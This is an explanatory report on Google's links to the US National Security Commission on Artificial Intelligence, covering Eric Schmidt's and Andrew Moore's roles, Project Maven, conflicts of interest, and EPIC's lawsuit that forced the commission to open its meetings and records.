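# Google and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

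## What was the commission, and how did people from Google come to sit on it?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary federal body that advised the US Congress and President on AI from 2018 to 2021. Most of its 15 members came from technology companies, research institutes, and the defence and intelligence sectors. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011. Another member, the computer scientist Andrew Moore, became head of Google Cloud's AI division two months before the commission first met. Google Cloud sells computing services to other organisations. The commission advised on research funding, the military use of AI and the government's dealings with industry, and Google had a business interest in all three. Any account of Google's influence has to distinguish between Google as a company, Moore as its employee,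 and Schmidt as a former executive with a fortune of his own.

### What Congress asked for

Section 1051 of U.S. Congress' *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018) created the commission. The Act, one of the yearly laws that set US defence policy, became law on 13 August 2018. Section 1051 required the commission to work out how the country could "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for its security and defence, and it provided up to $10 million, according to FedScoop's *Alphabet, Microsoft leaders named to National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*.

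The statute listed ten subjects for the commission to review, which NSCAI (2020) set out in organisational papers that it later released. Some were matters of state: the risks of military AI, the law of armed conflict, the danger of escalation, ethics, and foreign investment. Others were close to the business of any large AI company: public-private partnerships, funding for basic and advanced research, incentives to recruit AI talent, and ways to get defence-related industries to share open training data. The last item covered anything else relevant to the common defence.

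An advisory commission cannot pass a law or order an agency to do anything, but it can give finished text to people who have that power. Congress passes an NDAA every year, so there is always another bill that could carry a proposal. Leaders of the two armed services committees, which draft the bill, had chosen four of the commissioners, including the chair and vice chair. When four commissioners testified at a House hearing, the presiding member welcomed them as members of "a commission created by this committee". NSCAI's *Final Report* included draft legislation and draft executive orders. According to its preface, the commissioners had sent in recommendations as they went along because they thought the technology was moving too fast for a single report at the end.

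Lawmakers put 19 of the recommendations into the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, the commission's former spokesperson Tara Rigler told The Batch (*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*). The count is the commission's own, and Congress might have passed some of those measures anyway. Still, 19 in one defence law is a lot for a body with about 20 staff.

### From first meeting to closure

The timetable in section 1051 was too tight. On 7 February 2019, the commission acknowledged in a letter to the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee that its first report was due two days later (NSCAI, 2020). The commission did not meet until its first plenary (a meeting of the whole commission) on 11 March 2019 near Washington, and the initial report followed on 31 July.

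According to that initial report, which EPIC's *Index of Exhibits* reproduces among papers for a lawsuit, the commissioners would meet as a full group every other month, and four working groups would meet monthly on research, national security applications, the workforce, and international competition and cooperation. Moore led the research group, which was to consider how the government could speed up "academic research and commercial innovation in AI". By July the commissioners and staff had heard more than 100 briefings, some classified.

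The commission sent Congress an interim report on 4 November 2019. In 2020 it moved to quarterly recommendations, issuing the first set in March, a second in July and another interim report in October. It also published a series of papers on the COVID-19 pandemic that year. It approved its final report on 1 March 2021 and closed on 1 October 2021, a year after the date first set in section 1051.

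The government argued that two disclosure laws, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), did not apply to the commission. It lost on both, the second time in *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. FOIA lets anyone request records that a federal agency already holds, and the agency must release them unless an exemption such as personal privacy applies. FACA requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers, even if nobody requests it. This report also refers to special government employees, who serve the government part-time or temporarily, may keep outside jobs, and must follow federal ethics rules while they serve.

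### Who chose the 15 members

Section 1051 gave the Secretary of Defense two appointments and the Secretary of Commerce one. The other twelve went to the senior Republican and senior Democrat on the armed services, intelligence and commerce committees of each house, who had one each.

The appointments were somewhat rushed. The deadline was 13 November 2018, and on that day Representative Mac Thornberry of Texas, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, appointed Schmidt in one sentence in the Congressional Record. In the same day's record, Pallone (2018), in *Appointment of Individual to National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, named a stand-in to keep his right to choose, and said that he would replace the stand-in later. Senator Mark Warner first picked Senator Martin Heinrich, but had to choose someone else when the Senate Ethics Committee advised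 that Heinrich could not serve, Inside Defense reported. The final members are listed below, with their nominators as given by NSCAI and Inside Defense.

| Member | Affiliation in early 2019 | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Technical adviser to Alphabet | Rep. Mac Thornberry (R) |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | Center for a New American Security | Sen. Jack Reed (D) |
| Safra Catz | Oracle | Rep. Devin Nunes (R) |
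| Steve Chien | Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Rep. Adam Schiff (D) |
| Mignon Clyburn | Open Society Foundation | Rep. Frank Pallone (D) |
| Chris Darby | In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed venture fund | Sen. Mark Warner (D) |
| Kenneth Ford | Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Sen. Bill Nelson (D) |
| José-Marie Griffiths | Dakota State University | Sen. John Thune (R) |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft Research | Rep. Adam Smith (D) |
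| Andy Jassy | Amazon Web Services | Rep. Greg Walden (R) |
| Gilman Louie | Alsop Louie Partners | Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross |
| William Mark | SRI International | Defense Secretary James Mattis |
| Jason Matheny | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Sen. Richard Burr (R) |
| Katharina McFarland | Cypress International | Sen. Jim Inhofe (R) |
| Andrew Moore | Google Cloud | Defense Secretary James Mattis |

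Google was therefore one of four large technology companies with someone on the commission, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Different people in different branches of government chose Schmidt and Moore, and none of them had a say in both choices, so a deliberate plan to give Google two seats is unlikely, though it still ended up with two. C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* described the company as "functionally represented twice" and predicted conclusions "agreeable to the existing technology sector".

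Louie, the Commerce Department's choice, was a third, weaker link to Google. Inside Defense listed him as a member of technical advisory boards at Google and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. His entry in NSCAI's *Commissioner Bios*, published in 2021, includes neither board, so he may have left them by then.

### Google and the Pentagon in 2018

The appointments came at the end of a bad year for Google's relations with the military. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, used AI to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage so that analysts did not have to watch every hour of it. Google Cloud had a contract to supply some of the technology. When this became widely known in March 2018, several thousand employees signed a protest letter and some resigned. In June the company told staff that it would not renew the contract.

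A few days later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI Principles. They ruled out AI for weapons, for surveillance that breaks internationally accepted norms, for uses that contravene international law and human rights, and for anything likely to cause overall harm. (Google dropped this list when it revised the Principles in February 2025.) Pichai also wrote that the company would keep working with governments and armed forces in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Google was therefore still open to defence customers but had given up certain kinds of work, and many people inside and outside the company were unsure where the boundary lay.

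In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and that it lacked government certifications required for parts of the contract. Its competitors stayed in, and Inside Defense noted that Oracle and Amazon were fighting each other in court over JEDI when their executives, Catz and Jassy, joined the commission.

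A seat was worth having because the commission would advise on how the armed forces should adopt AI, what ethical limits should apply, and how the government should work with the companies that build it. Google had just argued over those questions with its own workforce. Without Moore, three of Google's cloud competitors would have had current employees on the commission, while Google would have had only a former chief executive. The employees who had objected to Maven had no representative on it. The vice chair, Robert Work, had directed Maven as Deputy Secretary of Defense, as Doubleday (2019) pointed out in *Former Google CEO selected to lead National Security Commission on AI*.

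### Was Moore chosen as an academic or as a Google executive?

Moore was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh until 2006, when he became founding director of Google's engineering office in the city. In August 2014 he left Google, where he was a vice president, to become dean of the university's School of Computer Science.

At the end of August 2018, about two weeks after section 1051 became law, Moore announced that he was leaving the university, according to VentureBeat's *Google Cloud names Andrew Moore its new head of AI*. On 10 September, Diane Greene, then chief executive of Google Cloud, announced in *Google Cloud AI* (Greene, 2018) that he would take over its AI group at the end of the year and would be "advising in the meantime". In November, the Defense Department notified the Senate Armed Services Committee of its two choices. Moore stepped down as dean in December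 and started full-time at Google in January 2019.

Formally, Mattis picked a university dean. But Google had announced Moore as its next head of cloud AI two months before the notification reached the Senate, and by then he was already advising the company. The commission's own staff listed him as director of Google Cloud AI in draft biographies dated 17 December 2018, before he had started the job. The Pentagon could have chosen him purely as an academic only if it decided on him in the four weeks between the signing of the law and Greene's announcement, and then saw no reason to reconsider. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the department knew he was going to Google.

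It is harder to say whether the Pentagon chose Moore because of Google, since it declined to discuss the membership with Inside Defense. Another obvious reason to pick him was that he was already co-chairing a task force on AI and national security with Work at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Business Insider reported on that role when Google hired him, along with a talk in which he had said that drones could now watch "pretty much the whole world". A former Google employee told the outlet that hiring him was a "punch in the face" to the staff who had protested. A machine-learning specialist who got on with the Pentagon would have been an attractive candidate at either employer. His upcoming job running AI at Google Cloud may have made him more attractive, since the department had just lost Google's help on Maven, but that is a guess about motive.

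He was a Google employee for every meeting the commission held. The press release for the first plenary lists him as a Google vice president, and in November 2021, a month after the commission closed, Fortune still described him as running cloud AI there.

### Schmidt's remaining ties to Alphabet

Schmidt's links to the company were looser, and they ended one at a time. He became executive chairman of Google in 2011 and then of Alphabet, the parent company that Google created in 2015. He gave up that post in January 2018, seven months before the commission existed, but stayed on Alphabet's board and became a technical adviser.

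When Thornberry appointed him, Schmidt was an Alphabet director and had chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon on technology, since 2016. The commission announced him as its chair on 18 January 2019. His term on Alphabet's board ended that June, and he did not stand again. He left his job as an adviser to the company in February 2020, according to press reports a few months later.

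During his 32 months as chair, he was a director of Alphabet for about five months and an adviser to it for about thirteen. He was still an adviser when the commission set up its working groups and when it issued its interim report in November 2019. He had left that role by the time the commission sent its first quarterly recommendations to Congress in March 2020, and he held no post at the company while the commission drafted its final report.

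The commission's descriptions of Schmidt were not always exact. The draft biographies of December 2018 call him Alphabet's executive chairman, a post he had left nearly a year earlier. The press release of March 2019 gives only "Technical Advisor to Alphabet" and omits his directorship, then his more senior tie to the company. By 2021 the commission was listing him under Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture he had co-founded in 2017. He no longer had a title at Alphabet, but he still owned a large block of its shares.

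## What did Moore and Google do in and around the commission?

Moore's work for the commission is easiest to follow from 15 April to 10 September 2019, before the commission had recommended anything to Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington, sued for the commission's records and obtained 21 of his emails and calendar notices from this period, which it published (EPIC, 2020). Moore sent all 21, so any message he left unanswered is missing.

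### The research group and its matrix

Moore's research group, Working Group 1, also included Schmidt and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, so it contained both commissioners with close Google ties.

The commission's staff did most of the preparation. For the first meeting, on 8 May, they arranged briefings on research trends in the United States, China and Europe, on a 20-year research plan from two computing associations, and on the Pentagon's spending on AI. Moore approved the agenda and also asked for figures on how many people were starting degrees, doctorates and academic jobs in computer science, statistics and AI, split by gender and by whether they came from abroad. The Computing Research Association supplied 14 years of survey data, though none on statistics. The request was natural for a recent dean and not obviously commercial, although every AI company has an interest in the supply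 of graduates.

Moore was due to report to the full commission on 20 May, but his flight was five hours late. He arranged to report by phone instead, using a slide and talking points that staff had drafted. For the group's June meeting, he proposed that the commission first describe the AI capabilities it wanted the country to have, then work backwards to the research that would produce them. Staff put this proposal on the agenda, along with options for federal funding of AI research.

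The group's main product that summer was a matrix meant to define the research areas that the federal government should prioritise and to match each one to the capabilities it would make possible. It grew out of a list of six areas. In July Horvitz rewrote the descriptions, and Moore put them into a shared spreadsheet with some additions of his own. Horvitz then suggested a seventh area. Moore was willing to add it, but deferred to the executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, who he thought had a better idea of what the report's readers wanted. On 22 August Moore sent the matrix to all the commissioners and invited comments by email or on a call on 4 September. Steve Chien of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed an addition, and Moore agreed and gave everyone editing rights.

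Moore comes across as an organiser who was happy to be edited, and at least two people from outside Google changed the draft. Still, whoever writes a first draft has more say than those who comment on it. Before releasing the emails, the commission blacked out every research area and the four tasks that the group took on after its May meeting, citing the FOIA exemption for internal deliberations. Nobody outside the commission can therefore check whether the list of research areas favoured fields that mattered to Google.

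The published record from that autumn provides little of the missing information. The commissioners wrote in NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) that they could not yet "propose specific investment priorities in rank order attached to dollar figures".

Moore also lacked a security clearance for much of this period. On 12 April Bajraktari pressed him to submit the form, which asks for foreign travel and contacts. In May Moore was still filling it in and asked whether he could list only his major meetings with officials instead of everyone he had advised at a foreign company. He sent the finished form on 9 June, but learned four days later that the security office accepted only the electronic version. By then he was leaving on holiday. On 10 July, the day before a plenary in Cupertino, California, he asked whether he would have to miss the classified morning session, and Bajraktari confirmed that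 he would. The programme included briefings by the intelligence agencies on threats inside the United States. Moore planned to spend the time on research recommendations, at the request of the vice chair, Robert Work.

Moore could not attend the classified sessions in the first months, which counts against the worry that Google was learning secrets through him from the start. The emails end before it is clear whether he ever got his clearance.

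### Where Google turns up in the emails

On 1 August, commission staff held a call with Moore about a one-day workshop on AI and data, planned for 18 September. A staff member wrote to him afterwards, "as per your request", to ask for the names of two people they might invite. One was a university researcher, and the other was a contact for BigQuery, Google Cloud's service for storing and analysing large amounts of data, who could discuss encryption of stored data. Moore replied on 6 August with the name of a contact for Google storage in general, including BigQuery.

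The wording suggests that Moore had mentioned both people on the call. If so, he used his position to recommend a colleague who worked on a product sold by his division's parent business. The favour was small, and a data workshop needs people who run large data systems. The emails do not show whether the colleague was invited or attended.

Google also supplied the commission's email. On 12 April the chief of staff, Michael Gable, told commissioners that their official accounts ran on G Suite, Google's email and office software. He added that FOIA covered everything sent through them, the opposite of what the government later argued in court. Plenty of organisations used G Suite, and nothing in the emails connects Moore or Schmidt with the choice. Moore's invitation to his account expired, and he asked twice for another. He was using the account by 3 June, and had written from a different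 address until then. Because the commission removed the addresses, it is impossible to tell whether he had been doing its work from a Google account.

Moore's assistants were copied on much of the correspondence, as were those of several other commissioners. Moore worked full-time at Google, so his assistants were probably Google employees, in which case the company contributed some secretarial time.

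### Kent Walker at the commission's conference

Google's most public appearance was at a conference the commission held in Washington on 5 November 2019, the day after publishing its interim report. Schmidt and Work had been planning the event for months. In a message EPIC (2021) obtained, they told a contact in Congress that they wanted the Senate leaders, Mitch McConnell and Chuck Schumer, to take part, and added, "You are our most important customer."

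Schmidt shared the stage with Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had run Project Maven and now headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). Breaking Defense's *Google To Pentagon* (2019) called the session an "unlikely lovefest" and reported that Schmidt said he hoped to dispel the idea that Silicon Valley would refuse to work with the armed forces. VentureBeat's *The U.S. military, algorithmic warfare, and big tech* noted that the Pentagon created Maven after a recommendation by Schmidt and the Defense Innovation Board. Both outlets introduced Schmidt by his former posts at Google, although he was still a technical adviser to Alphabet.

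Walker had come to "set the record straight". Google was working with JAIC on cybersecurity, healthcare and business automation, and with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on making AI more robust, detecting deepfakes, and improving computer hardware as older methods reached their limits. Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* reported that Google wanted more defence work and was seeking further security certifications so that it could offer cloud services for classified data. Google had dropped out of the JEDI contract a year earlier partly because it lacked certifications, so Walker was telling an audience of defence officials that the company was removing that obstacle.

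He said that Google had pressed "the reset button" on Maven until it could write its own AI principles and set up internal reviews. He said the decision was about "a discrete contract" and was not a statement about Google's willingness to work with the Pentagon. He ruled out weapons mostly on practical grounds, saying that the technology was "nascent" and that weapons were "not an area that we're pursuing, given our background". A lack of experience rules out weapons less firmly than the outright ban in Google's AI Principles, because a company can gain experience.

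Shanahan said Google had stayed to the end of its contract and delivered products that his team was "very pleased with", and that some of its engineers had felt ostracised by colleagues for taking part. But he criticised the company for making "a strategic decision" not to talk about what it was doing. Defense One took this to mean that Google had not been fully open with its own employees. FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary’* also blames the Pentagon for failing to look after public perceptions of the project. Shanahan insisted that Maven "is not a weapons project", but Breaking Defense pointed out that software for analysing drone footage could still pick out targets for other forces to strike.

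He treated the protest as a failure of communication, but some of the protesters objected to the work itself, not only to how they had found out about it. None of the three men on stage was likely to raise that objection. Liz O'Sullivan, who had resigned from another Maven contractor, Clarifai, told VentureBeat that the commission lacked input from people opposed to autonomous weapons and that its organisers had "stacked the deck".

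The conference gave Google a chance to repair its reputation with the officials it hoped to sell to, and the commission's chair helped. The commission's interim report was less favorable to Google than its chair was. An appendix on the AI workforce argued that the government should train more of its own developers, and so depend less on a few universities and companies whose "relationship with the national security enterprise may not always be relied upon". The appendix did not name Google, but after Maven most readers would have recognized the reference. Work had also publicly attacked Google for doing AI research in China, which he said would indirectly help the Chinese military.

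### Who testified for whom

On 17 September 2020, Schmidt, Work and the commissioners Mignon Clyburn and José-Marie Griffiths testified for the commission before a House Armed Services subcommittee. *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2020) presented the commission's initial recommendations. Schmidt no longer held a post at Alphabet, so none of the four witnesses worked for Google. In effect, they were asking lawmakers to act on proposals while that year's defence bill was still open. In December, Congress enacted some of the commission's proposals, including one that made the head of JAIC report directly to the deputy secretary of defense, according to *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021), a WIRED article. JAIC was one of the customers that Walker had named.

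In March 2021 Schmidt testified again as chair, this time to ask Congress to take up the recommendations in the final report. He based his argument on competition with China. At an armed services hearing the month before, he had called the threat of Chinese leadership in key technologies "a national crisis" that had to be dealt with "directly, now".

On 3 May 2022, seven months after the commission closed, Moore testified before the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. In *Statement of Dr. Andrew Moore*, Moore (2022) gave his Google title first, then his past service on the commission and his current seat on the task force for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a proposed public supply of computing power for researchers. He also said that he had advised the Defense Department as a member of Google Cloud's leadership.

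Moore urged the Pentagon to use AI to defend its networks, to connect data held in separate systems, and to give non-programmers on its staff tools they could use within hours or days. He asked for investment in "cloud migration, data set curation, API management, network connectivity" (APIs let programs exchange data) and suggested that the committee keep encouraging "modern, cloud-based technologies".

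Google Cloud sold most of this. Moore named several of its products, including Vertex AI, which he said let data scientists train models five times faster than traditional tools did. He described a project in which Google's software found rust in drone photographs of Navy ships, saving thousands of hours a year. He told the senators that the Pentagon's difficulty was "not a procurement issue" but a lack of leaders who would consider AI in the first place, yet much of what he recommended would have to be bought. He also favoured using several cloud suppliers, which he expected to increase competition and lower prices. He may well be right, and the arrangement would also suit Google, which had walked away from the Pentagon's largest cloud contract.

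In his spoken remarks, Moore made a less commercial request, asking the subcommittee to "give support to your central AI leaders." The Pentagon had just appointed its first chief digital and AI officer, and he worried that support for the post would turn out to be "just lots of talk", Breaking Defense reported.

All of this happened openly, and the senators knew that Moore was a Google executive. He praised the commission's "strong recommendations" before making his own, and his time on the commission probably gave his advice more weight than an ordinary supplier's.

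### Submissions, briefings, staff and recusals

Apart from Moore, Google as a company had contact with the commission's staff. The interim report lists it among about 170 organisations that staff dealt with between March and October 2019. The list also includes Amazon and Microsoft, but not Oracle, the fourth large technology company with a commissioner. Some likely critics are on it too, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch's campaign against autonomous weapons. The commission said that staff had received briefings from such organisations, but did not specify who from Google met them, how often, or about what. The report describes the list as incomplete, and EPIC complained that the commission had been selective about which names it published.

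There are no known written comments from Google to NSCAI. In May 2020, the commission invited public comments, saying it might publish them and would send them to the National Archives when it closed. The Archives could therefore hold an unpublished submission from Google. Google also had less need to submit comments because one of its executives led one of the commission's working groups.

There is no sign that Google lent staff to the commission either, though the evidence is thin. NSCAI's *Staff List* names employees, interns and outside contributors but doesn't give their employers. In the *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Final Report*, the commission thanked organisations that had lent it civilian and military personnel, which suggests they were government departments. The closest link to Google is Heather Roff, who advised on ethics for the interim report. She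 had been a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but had moved to Johns Hopkins University by then.

There is no record of Moore recusing himself (stepping aside from a matter because of his job). His 21 emails do not mention recusal, even where staff asked him for a Google contact. He may not have needed to recuse himself, since advising on national research priorities is very different from awarding a contract. A recusal could also have been recorded in his ethics paperwork, but the government blacked out the details of commissioners' forms before releasing them. When WIRED asked the companies in 2021 whether their role had created conflicts of interest, Moore did not answer the question, but said he was honoured to have served and hoped the work would "strengthen American AI leadership".

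## Did Schmidt's private interests conflict with his role, and how open was the commission?

The commission's advice could affect two kinds of private interest Schmidt held. He owned a large block of Alphabet shares, so he still stood to gain from Google's success after his jobs there ended. He also invested through his own funds and foundations, largely in companies outside Google. Anyone could look up the Alphabet shares, but the other investments were much harder to trace, and the government blacked out the details of the commissioners' ethics forms.

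### The Alphabet shares

In April 2020, about halfway through his term, Schmidt held 3.94 million Class B shares, with ten votes each, and 107,130 Class A shares, with one vote each, according to Alphabet's *2020 Proxy Statement*, a yearly notice to shareholders. This gave him 5.2% of the votes, more than anyone except Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Excluding any non-voting shares he owned, his holding was worth roughly $4.5 billion at about $1,122 a share, the price Alphabet used to value its directors' stock awards in July 2019.

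A year later, Schmidt had about a sixth fewer voting shares, leaving him with 4.5% of the votes, according to Alphabet's *2021 Proxy Statement*. He was still one of the company's largest individual owners when the commission approved its final report.

Schmidt's ties to Google in 2019 were also closer than the title "technical adviser" suggests. Like Moore, he was a Google employee during the commission's first year. When he chaired the first plenary in March, his salary was $1.25 million a year and he sat on Alphabet's board. Alphabet's *2019 Proxy Statement* (2019) does not list him among the independent directors. On 24 April he agreed to stay on as an adviser for $1 a year, but his total pay for 2019 still came to $3.4 million, most of it earnings on pay he had deferred.

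Schmidt still had a small business link to Google after he left his job there. In 2020 Google paid about $890,000 for aircraft hangar space to a company that Schmidt, Page and Brin owned in equal parts through their own firms. Alphabet judged that none of the three had a material interest in the deal, and the money was trivial compared with the value of Schmidt's shares.

The commission probably could not have moved Alphabet's share price much. FedScoop's *National Security Commission on AI needs to be more transparent, court rules* reported that one of the commission's main requests was for the government to double its funding for AI research and then double it again. That would help the whole field, and a company of Alphabet's size would gain little from it directly. Schmidt's shares were also publicly known. In September 2020, Fortune (2020) mentioned his "huge holding" in Alphabet and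 his AI start-ups while reporting that he and politicians appeared to be stoking fears about China.

### Investments in AI start-ups

In October 2022, a year after the commission closed, CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired it. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*, a summary of another outlet's report, reports at least 57 investments by his venture funds and other funds in which he had a stake, though that count may cover a longer period.

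A few of Schmidt's deals involved Google. GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm, put about $7 million into Viz.ai, which makes AI software for medical images, in the second half of 2019, and another $2 million in March 2021. Innovation Endeavors II, a fund in which Schmidt was the sole limited partner (an investor who supplies money but does not run the fund), invested in Viz.ai alongside GV. In August 2019 a related fund, in which he held about 18%, put $10 million into Replica, which tracks how people and goods move around cities. Replica began inside Sidewalk Labs, another Alphabet business. Alphabet said Schmidt had no material interest in either transaction.

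Schmidt's investments in start-ups were probably a more serious conflict than his Alphabet shares, even though they involved far less money. The commission was advising the government on how to buy and use commercial AI, and a young company's survival can depend on a single government contract. Lawmakers who heard Schmidt testify knew about his past at Google but had no public list of the start-ups he partly owned.

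Walter Shaub, a former director of the federal Office of Government Ethics, told CNBC that this was a conflict of interest even if it was technically legal. Schmidt's spokesperson said that he had complied fully with the rules. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any, and noted that Congress had designed the commission as a panel of industry insiders. The commission was open about this. In March 2021 testimony, Schmidt and colleagues described the members as "a diverse group of technologists, business executives" and others.

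Shaub and the spokesperson could both be right, because the legal definition of a conflict of interest is narrower than the everyday one. As a special government employee, Schmidt could keep his outside interests, but federal criminal law barred him from taking part in a "particular matter" that would affect his own finances, such as a contract or a rule aimed at a specific group of companies. Most of what the commission discussed was broad policy, which usually falls outside that definition, so a person could legally recommend more public spending on AI while owning AI companies.

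Schmidt had to disclose his finances to the government, but not to the public. Records released in November 2020, during EPIC's case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, showed that he had filed a 38-page ethics form, but the government blacked out the details of commissioners' forms. Part-time advisers normally file such forms confidentially, so Schmidt did not get special treatment. But outsiders cannot check whether he listed the start-ups, or whether an ethics official asked him to sell anything or stay out of particular discussions. Even if Congress wanted industry insiders, that does not justify keeping their holdings from the people they were advising.

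### The Chinese fund and the trip to Beijing

In April 2024 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, published two further findings in *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry*, one about an investment and the other about the commission's staff.

Schmidt and his wife controlled a nonprofit called the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. Its tax filings show that in 2019 it put nearly $17 million into Gaoling Feeder Ltd. A feeder fund collects money from investors and passes it to a larger fund, in this case one run by Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm. Hillhouse had set up a $150 million AI fund with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2016. It had also led a $55 million investment in Yitu, whose facial recognition software China's Ministry of Public Security uses. The commission's final report called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth"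 in a passage on competing with China. The nonprofit's most recent tax filing at the time of the findings still valued its investment at more than $16 million.

The investment is embarrassing for Schmidt, who was warning Congress about Chinese AI, but it is weak evidence that money shaped his advice. A stake in Chinese technology companies would have given him a reason to be lenient toward China, and the commission took a hard line. Hillhouse, not Schmidt, chose the companies, and any profit would go to the nonprofit. The investment matters more as an example of what the public could not see at the time.

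The finding about staff is more serious because it may involve a broken rule. In September 2019, an employee of Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's private philanthropic venture, emailed the commission's director of research and analysis about AI-related meetings that Schmidt might hold "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China that November. The employee copied in the executive director, Ylli Bajraktari. The research director replied the same day that they would be "happy to help out". The Schmidt Futures employee then assigned tasks, including a one-page note on interesting companies in Beijing and a follow-up with former government contacts.

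Schmidt flew to China on 19 November, two weeks after the commission's conference in Washington, and came back on 24 November. He dined with Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who now ran an investment firm backing Chinese AI companies. He also appeared at a round table with Neil Shen, the founding partner of Sequoia Capital China, and met Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. Although his warnings in Washington were much starker, he told Fu that the United States should treat China as a competitor and not as an enemy, and should allow it to develop AI, according to a summary by her research centre at Tsinghua University.

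The Justice Department's rules forbid special government employees to use "public office for private gain" or to ask a subordinate to spend official time on anything except official duties. The Tech Transparency Project argued that the request could have broken these rules, which seems fair, since the email described the meetings as personal. But the request came from Schmidt's employee, and the emails do not establish that he told the employee to send it. The names of the people who received the tasks are blacked out, so they may have worked for Schmidt Futures. The emails also do not show what the commission's staff recommended or how long they spent on it. Schmidt Futures did not respond to the group's request for comment.

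### How EPIC opened up the commission

The commission held five plenary meetings between March 2019 and January 2020. All were closed to the public, and the commission announced none of them in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. In *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, Levine (2020) reported critics' complaint that the commission acknowledged meetings only afterward and gave few details of what members were deciding.

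The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the Defense Department for the commission's records in February 2019 and wrote to the commission itself on 11 September. It wanted existing records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and advance notice of meetings and access to them under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. On 27 September, it sued the commission, Schmidt and the Defense Department in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The commission had never received a FOIA request before EPIC's and had no system for answering one. In October, Judge Trevor McFadden declined to order faster processing because EPIC had not shown that the delay would cause irreparable harm.

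The first question was whether the commission was an "agency", since FOIA applies only to agencies. The government argued that it was not, because it only gave advice and had no real authority. It also argued that a literal reading of the law would upset the separation of powers, because members of Congress had picked most of the commissioners. McFadden (2019) rejected both arguments on 3 December in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. The judge compared the government's invitation to ignore the law's text to "a stranger offering candy to a child". FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had used almost exactly those words when it created the commission. The same law exempted another body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, from FOIA, so Congress knew how to grant an exemption when it wanted to.

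The commission handed over its first 105 pages in January 2020. The government then argued that, because the court had found the commission to be an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee under FACA. McFadden rejected that argument on 1 June in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020), finding that FOIA and FACA could both apply because their demands on the commission did not conflict.

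The government's fallback argument was that the commissioners, including Schmidt and Moore, were permanent part-time federal employees. FACA exempts committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. The argument would have kept the public out by treating a group that included executives from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle as ordinary government staff. McFadden replied that the members had day jobs, met irregularly, and served on a body that Congress had made temporary. He cited an appeals court's earlier worry that agencies could easily dodge FACA by appointing private citizens as special government employees.

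The judge dismissed EPIC's claims under a third law, the Administrative Procedure Act, because the commission could not issue binding decisions or compel anyone to testify. But he ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its records.

### What changed after the rulings

The commission presented itself as quick to comply with the ruling. Its spokesperson, Tara Rigler, told FedScoop that it had since filed a charter as an advisory committee, and the commission announced a public meeting for 20 July 2020. It live-streamed the meeting, where members voted unanimously for a set of recommendations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). It also approved its final report in public.

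The commission was less open earlier on. EPIC (2020) found that a briefing its members received in early 2019 on best practice for advisory commissions contained no recommendations about transparency or public participation. The commission talked to many outside groups while its meetings were closed, and it published an interim report. But it opened its meetings only after the government had fought EPIC in court for eight months and lost twice. The unanimous vote at the first open meeting also suggests that the members had settled most of their differences beforehand.

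Schmidt gave up his last post at Alphabet in February 2020, five months before the commission's first public meeting. Every plenary he chaired while working for the company was therefore closed to the public.

Because of the lawsuit, the commission released records to EPIC in 14 batches up to February 2021, and other agencies released more. The records included agendas and conclusions from the working groups, and emails from Schmidt, Moore, Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Heavy redaction limited their value. One exchange concerned a footnote in the interim report that sharply criticised the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which applies to Google among many other companies. The commission blacked out the names of the people writing, so readers cannot tell whether anyone with a commercial interest was involved.

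The two sides settled in July 2021. Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported that they filed to end the case on 6 July and the court dismissed it the next day. The settlement dealt with EPIC's legal fees. By then EPIC had obtained thousands of pages, according to EPIC (2021), and the commission had less than three months left.

### The Special Competitive Studies Project

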